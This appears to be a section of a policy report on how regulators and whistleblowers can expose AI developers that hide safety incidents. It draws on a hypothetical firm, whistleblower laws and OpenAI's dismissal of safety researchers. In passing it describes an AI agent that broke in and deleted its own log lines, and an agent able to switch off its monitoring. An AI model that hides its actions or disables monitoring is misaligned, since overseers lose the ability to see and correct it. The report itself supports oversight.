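Suppose Larkfield would gain $50 million by concealing a bad test result that would otherwise delay a release. If the largest possible fine were $1 million, as it is for a first violation in Illinois, the company would profit even if it were certain to be caught.

European law allows much larger fines. If Larkfield has an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover is $600 million, and concealment stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds about 8.3%. An auditor who reads 500 of 10,000 records has a 5% chance of finding a single concealed result. The expected fine is then $30 million, which is less than the gain from concealment. If she reads 1,000 records, the chance doubles and the expected fine rises to $60 million, so honest reporting becomes cheaper.

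This is too optimistic. The auditor has to recognise the result, and the regulator then has to prove a violation and impose the maximum fine, which is unlikely for a first offence. If only one discovery in four led to such a fine, reading 1,000 records would produce an expected fine of $15 million. The gain could also be far more than $50 million if the company thinks it is in a race to build the most powerful models. But Larkfield might also lose customers or face lawsuits.

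A manager who hides a result may get a bonus this year, while shareholders pay the fine three years later. Personal penalties, such as dismissal or prosecution, might therefore deter the manager more than a fine on the company.

Large penalties can make oversight worse. If a company faces a fine for every incident it has recorded but not reported, its lawyers may decide that it should record fewer. A regulator can counter this by punishing missing logs as severely as the incidents they might have shown. It can also treat companies leniently when they report their own mistakes, which reduces what they gain by hiding them. However, a company might exploit this leniency by concealing an incident until somebody is about to discover it and then reporting it.

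Not everyone responds to penalties as the formula predicts, either. When UNSCOM designed its long-term monitoring of Iraq, it assumed that Iraq would have a strong incentive to obey and would fear getting caught. Iraq imported banned gyroscopes for long-range missiles in 1995, even though it was under severe economic sanctions and an oil embargo that it badly wanted the Security Council to lift.

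## How employees can report what is being hidden

An auditor who reads 500 of Larkfield's 10,000 records will probably miss the one ticket that describes an agent's break-in as a misplaced password. The engineer who opened the ticket saw that the agent had deleted its log lines, knows which label her manager chose, and could tell an overseer which ticket to read.

Employees also know things that nobody wrote down. One may have heard an executive say that bad news could wait until after a launch. Another may know that a colleague ran a test and never recorded the result.

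### How often insiders expose wrongdoing

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly asks its members how the frauds they investigated came to light. Its 2024 survey covered 1,921 cases in 138 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal auditors 14% and external auditors 3%. Just over half the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed a little over a fifth of all the cases.

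The members described cases they had worked on, so the sample was not random and excluded undetected fraud. Most of the cases also involved people stealing from their own employer, which wanted to catch them. By contrast, an employee who reports that her company misled an evaluator is accusing the people who decide her pay.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds by large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, 7%.

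Financial rewards made a large difference. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. But 82% of the employees who exposed cases and whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

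These cases are more than twenty years old, and they too include only frauds that were discovered. Accounting fraud also differs from hiding a dangerous model, because investors who lose money have a strong reason to investigate. The percentages can't be applied directly to AI developers. But in both studies employees exposed more cases than outside auditors did, although auditors had a formal right to see the companies' accounts.

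### Which reports the law protects

American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so an employee needs to know which reports the law protects. California's SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

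The Act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Larkfield's engineer probably qualifies, but an outside contractor or a support colleague who took the customer's complaint about the break-in probably doesn't.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) criticise the Act in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* for protecting safety warnings only when the risk is catastrophic. That criticism of how the Act treats dangers is fair, but its protection for reporting violations may matter more for concealment. The Act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who reports one doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is likely. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of law to the government or a manager.

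Neither law helps much when a danger is smaller than a catastrophe and involves no broken rule. Suppose Larkfield's engineers discover that an agent can switch off their monitoring program, and the company keeps using the agent without lying to anyone or harming a customer. In most states, Larkfield could legally dismiss an employee for warning the government. New York is an exception, because its general law covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and told the government.

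The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its labour committee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect people who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. According to Grassley's announcement on Capitol Releases, people who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, along with back pay and damages. Companies couldn't use employment contracts to force them into private arbitration.

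In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take office in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The bill offers no financial reward, so it would probably produce fewer reports than a law that offered one, judging by the health care figures.

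European law covers more people. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it protects former employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders as well as current staff. They may report to an authority without telling the company first. If the company then punishes them, it has to prove that it acted for another reason. The directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if the conduct is technically lawful.

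The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts encrypted reports in any official EU language, and people can stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions. An engineer in California could use the tool, but the EU Whistleblower Directive probably wouldn't protect her if she lost her job for reporting, because it works through the employment laws of EU countries.

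Once a developer's shares are listed in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects its employees, as it already does those of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Act covers employees who report certain frauds and breaches of securities rules to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that they need not prove that the company intended to retaliate, only that their report contributed to its decision to punish them. But to be protected for reporting a hidden danger, an employee would have to connect it to one of those frauds or breaches, for instance by showing that the company had told investors its models were safe when it knew otherwise.

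### Trade secrets and private evaluators

An employee may have to reveal a trade secret to expose a danger. A 2016 federal law gives her immunity from trade secret lawsuits if she discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include it in a court filing under seal.

That immunity doesn't cover disclosures to a private evaluator such as METR, which is neither a government official nor her lawyer. The law does cover disclosures that reach an official "indirectly", so she might argue that she was using the evaluator to pass the information to one. Relying on that argument would be a considerable risk, and it would fail if the danger didn't involve a violation of the law.

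An employee who suspects a violation would be safer telling her own lawyer and letting the lawyer approach the authorities. The company can also permit her to share particular secrets with an evaluator, since authorised disclosure isn't theft. Even full immunity would protect her only from a trade secret lawsuit, and the company could still dismiss her unless another law forbade it.

### Six places to take a concern

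Larkfield's engineer has six main choices. The protections in the table are American unless it says otherwise.

| Channel | Who may use it | What they may disclose | Protection | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal anonymous line | Covered employees of large developers, by right in California; others if the company agrees | Almost anything, because it stays inside the company | SB 53 for covered employees; general state law for reports of violations | Managers guess who wrote the report, or investigate themselves |
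| Board | Anyone who can reach a director | Company secrets relevant to the directors' work | Probably the same as for telling a manager, though the wording leaves room for dispute | The director tells the chief executive, or can't check the claim |
| External evaluator | Staff the company allows to speak to it | Only what the contract and company rules permit | No specific law | The company treats the conversation as a leak |
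| Regulator or attorney general | Anyone | Evidence of a suspected violation, including trade secrets | SB 53, state law and, in Europe, the directive | The danger breaks no law, or officials lack the expertise to assess it |
| Legislature | Anyone | The same, if told in confidence | Sarbanes-Oxley for fraud at listed companies; little for lawful dangers | Members lack time, or use the story against their opponents |
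| Press | Anyone | Nothing the employee has a duty to keep secret, with exceptions in Europe | Very little; the EU directive allows it mainly as a last resort | The company finds the source, or the story gets the details wrong |

The least dangerous way for an employee to start is to use the company's anonymous reporting line. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have one, to update the employee every month and to show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. But anonymity may not hide who made the report. If only an engineer and her manager know that log lines were deleted, for example, he will recognise the report as hers.

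Executives don't always respect anonymity. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, had the bank's security staff try to identify the author of an anonymous letter criticising someone he had recruited. They failed, and Staley said he had mistakenly believed the attempt was allowed. British regulators fined him about £642,000 in 2018.

A director can overrule managers, but an evaluator is more likely to understand what a deleted log line means and can sometimes check an engineer's claim in the company's own systems. The evaluator usually can't protect the engineer after she reports, however. A regulator has more power to protect her and to demand documents, as long as she can connect her concern to a law.

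A legislature can summon executives and question them in public, as the Senate could have done after Peiter Zatko testified about Twitter. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have signalled they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Congress may therefore be more interested in an engineer's relevant evidence than it would have been a year earlier.

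Journalists can publish within days, and the public first learned of several incidents at OpenAI from newspapers. But a press report can lead the company to search for the source, and it may suspect someone who spoke only to an evaluator.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreements also forbade them to mention the promise. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned.

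Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI that April because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and he refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the clause but should have. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, and nobody has shown that he knew how managers were using the clause.

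OpenAI withdrew the terms within days. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise, unless the company had made them the same promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could illegally discourage people from talking to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

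A former employee who followed OpenAI's exit agreement couldn't have told an overseer why she was silent. The agreements don't prove that OpenAI was hiding any particular danger, since many companies dislike public criticism. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, gives such agreements as a main reason for his bill.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

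On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The researchers had also argued against designing models that write down less of their reasoning. People can read the written reasoning to see whether an agent plans to misbehave, and OpenAI staff had used it to investigate the attack. In August, Balesni and some colleagues proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Balesni said he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive.

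The *Wall Street Journal* gave the fullest account of the dismissals, in an article republished by Mint. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". The company opened an investigation into the leak.

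Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, as the suspected leaker. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling Greenblatt about its model designs. Greenblatt had written a proposal similar to Balesni's and had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. He denies being the source and says he never gives confidential information to reporters. METR has since hired him.

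OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set the messaging app Signal to delete their chats with Greenblatt automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 pm, and dismissed them. Each says OpenAI gave a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | Reply |
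|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he had communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" with a third party | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said or done wrong |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared company secrets, and OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt |
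| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately |

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with researchers outside the company. Korbak wrote that he believed he had lost his job for warning about monitoring, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

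OpenAI replied the next day that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendation on monitoring, said it was still committed to outside evaluators, and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns.

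KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, the three broke its policies more than once, and their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved Signal for this use, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Wang says she was told she was fired for accessing the email account, but the spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

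OpenAI has not said publicly what the larger breach was, and Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company's statement did not identify it. Nobody has published evidence that any of the three leaked a secret, or that OpenAI dismissed them for their views. METR, which took part in the conversations with Korbak, declined to comment.

Wiblin thought the reasons looked like pretexts, because they were weak and different for each person even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same time. The timing is suspicious, but a single leak investigation could explain it, especially if the company suspected the three of talking to the same person. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi believes most outsiders sided with the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. He concedes the company might have good legal and practical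 reasons for not explaining itself.

That record includes Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he had really lost his job for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't determine from the public accounts why either person was dismissed.

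The deleted messages made the October dispute harder to resolve. Korbak called automatic deletion a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and it does limit what a thief can learn from a stolen phone. But if the messages showed no wrongdoing, the researchers had also deleted the best evidence in their favour.

A lawsuit could make OpenAI produce its investigation file. SB 53 doesn't list private evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely report, so Korbak's conversations with METR would be a weak basis for a claim. Balesni's discussion with a senior executive might be a stronger basis, if he was a covered employee and reasonably believed he was describing a catastrophic risk.

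The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to move away from METR, but the company signed a new agreement with METR in November.

### Secrecy and fear

Developers have good reasons to investigate leaks. A rival could save months of work by learning how a company designed its best model, and a hostile government would gain even more. A few weeks before the dismissals, authorities arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, The Free Press Journal reports. On 29 September two senators introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and prevent the theft of their models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A developer would struggle to meet such rules if it let employees decide privately which secrets to share.

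Employees can also be wrong. An engineer may see an alarming transcript without knowing that a colleague had instructed the model to behave that way for a test. If she goes to a newspaper first, the company may have to reveal confidential details to correct her.

However, Korbak says former colleagues have told the three fired researchers that they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or speak to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang also worries employees will be too frightened to tell auditors what is happening.

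Even a moderate increase in fear could make concealment much easier. Suppose 20 people at Larkfield know about a hidden incident, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If a dismissal frightens them and each person's chance drops to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 33%.

| People who know | Chance of a report at 10% each | Chance of a report at 2% each |
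|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 6% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 50 | 99% | 64% |

These figures are invented, and colleagues don't decide independently, since people who see one person speak up may follow her or let her take the risk alone. But the figures show why a company is less likely to be exposed by a whistleblower when it restricts a secret to three people.

A company can dismiss someone for selling its secrets without frightening many honest employees, as long as they know what he did. OpenAI's vague explanation probably does more harm, because an employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR was forbidden may avoid talking to METR at all. OpenAI could have given each researcher a specific written reason without publishing it, and asked its independent directors to review the evidence.

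### Making it safer to speak

The three researchers asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules should cover which messaging apps are approved, how long to keep messages, who can answer questions quickly and what happens after an honest mistake. If the company wants staff to stop using disappearing messages, it could provide a secure channel and let the evaluator keep a copy of the conversations.

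Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, employees should share information except in certain categories. One of these is model architectures, which the company considers especially likely to leak. The rule is clear, but it would exclude some of what Balesni and Korbak were worried about, because a model's architecture can determine whether people can read its reasoning. Anthropic could let its staff tell METR that a planned design would make monitoring harder, while still barring them from explaining how the design works.

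Evaluators also need to speak to employees without managers present, which METR has asked developers to allow. If an evaluator asks to see only Larkfield's engineer and then reports the deleted log lines, the manager will know who told her. If she picks 20 people from the full staff list and interviews each for half an hour, the manager will find it harder to tell. She should choose the names herself. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research lets OpenAI choose who is interviewed, so it could leave out the employees with the most to report.

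Employees also need a confidential way to share information with internal investigations. The law firm that reviewed Altman's 2023 dismissal reportedly didn't offer one, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, which cites the *Washington Post*.

A company should publish its whistleblowing policy so that employees, applicants and overseers can check it for the kind of clause OpenAI withdrew in 2024. OpenAI published its own policy that October. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading AI companies to have published a full policy. OpenAI's later dismissals show that even a published policy can do little to reassure people who don't trust the company to follow it.

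Before reporting anything, an employee may need advice from outside the company, and she can ask her own lawyer which channel the law protects. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, call for secure networks that connect AI workers with journalists, lawyers and state attorneys general. They have an interest in the idea because they co-founded Psst.org, a secure platform for whistleblowers in technology companies. They admit that recent disclosures haven't meaningfully slowed AI development and that few laws protect whistleblowers.

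An information escrow could help employees who are afraid to be the first to report something. The employee gives a sealed report to a trusted outside body, which releases it only if a second employee describes the same event. Callisto, an American nonprofit, uses this method for victims of sexual assault. Larkfield's engineer would be less exposed if a colleague had also reported the deleted log lines. However, a report about an urgent danger might go unread until a second one arrived.

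Retaliation often comes months after a report, as a poor review or a missed promotion. The board could have somebody outside management compare each known whistleblower's pay, duties and reviews with those of similar colleagues after six months, a year and two years. That person would need to keep the list of whistleblowers confidential, because a manager could use it to punish them. If several had left or lost responsibilities while their colleagues had not, the board should investigate.

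British financial regulators require large banks and insurers to appoint a director to oversee whistleblowing and to give the board a yearly report on it. These firms must also tell the regulator if they lose an employment tribunal case to a whistleblower. An AI regulator could adopt the same rules without access to developers' trade secrets.
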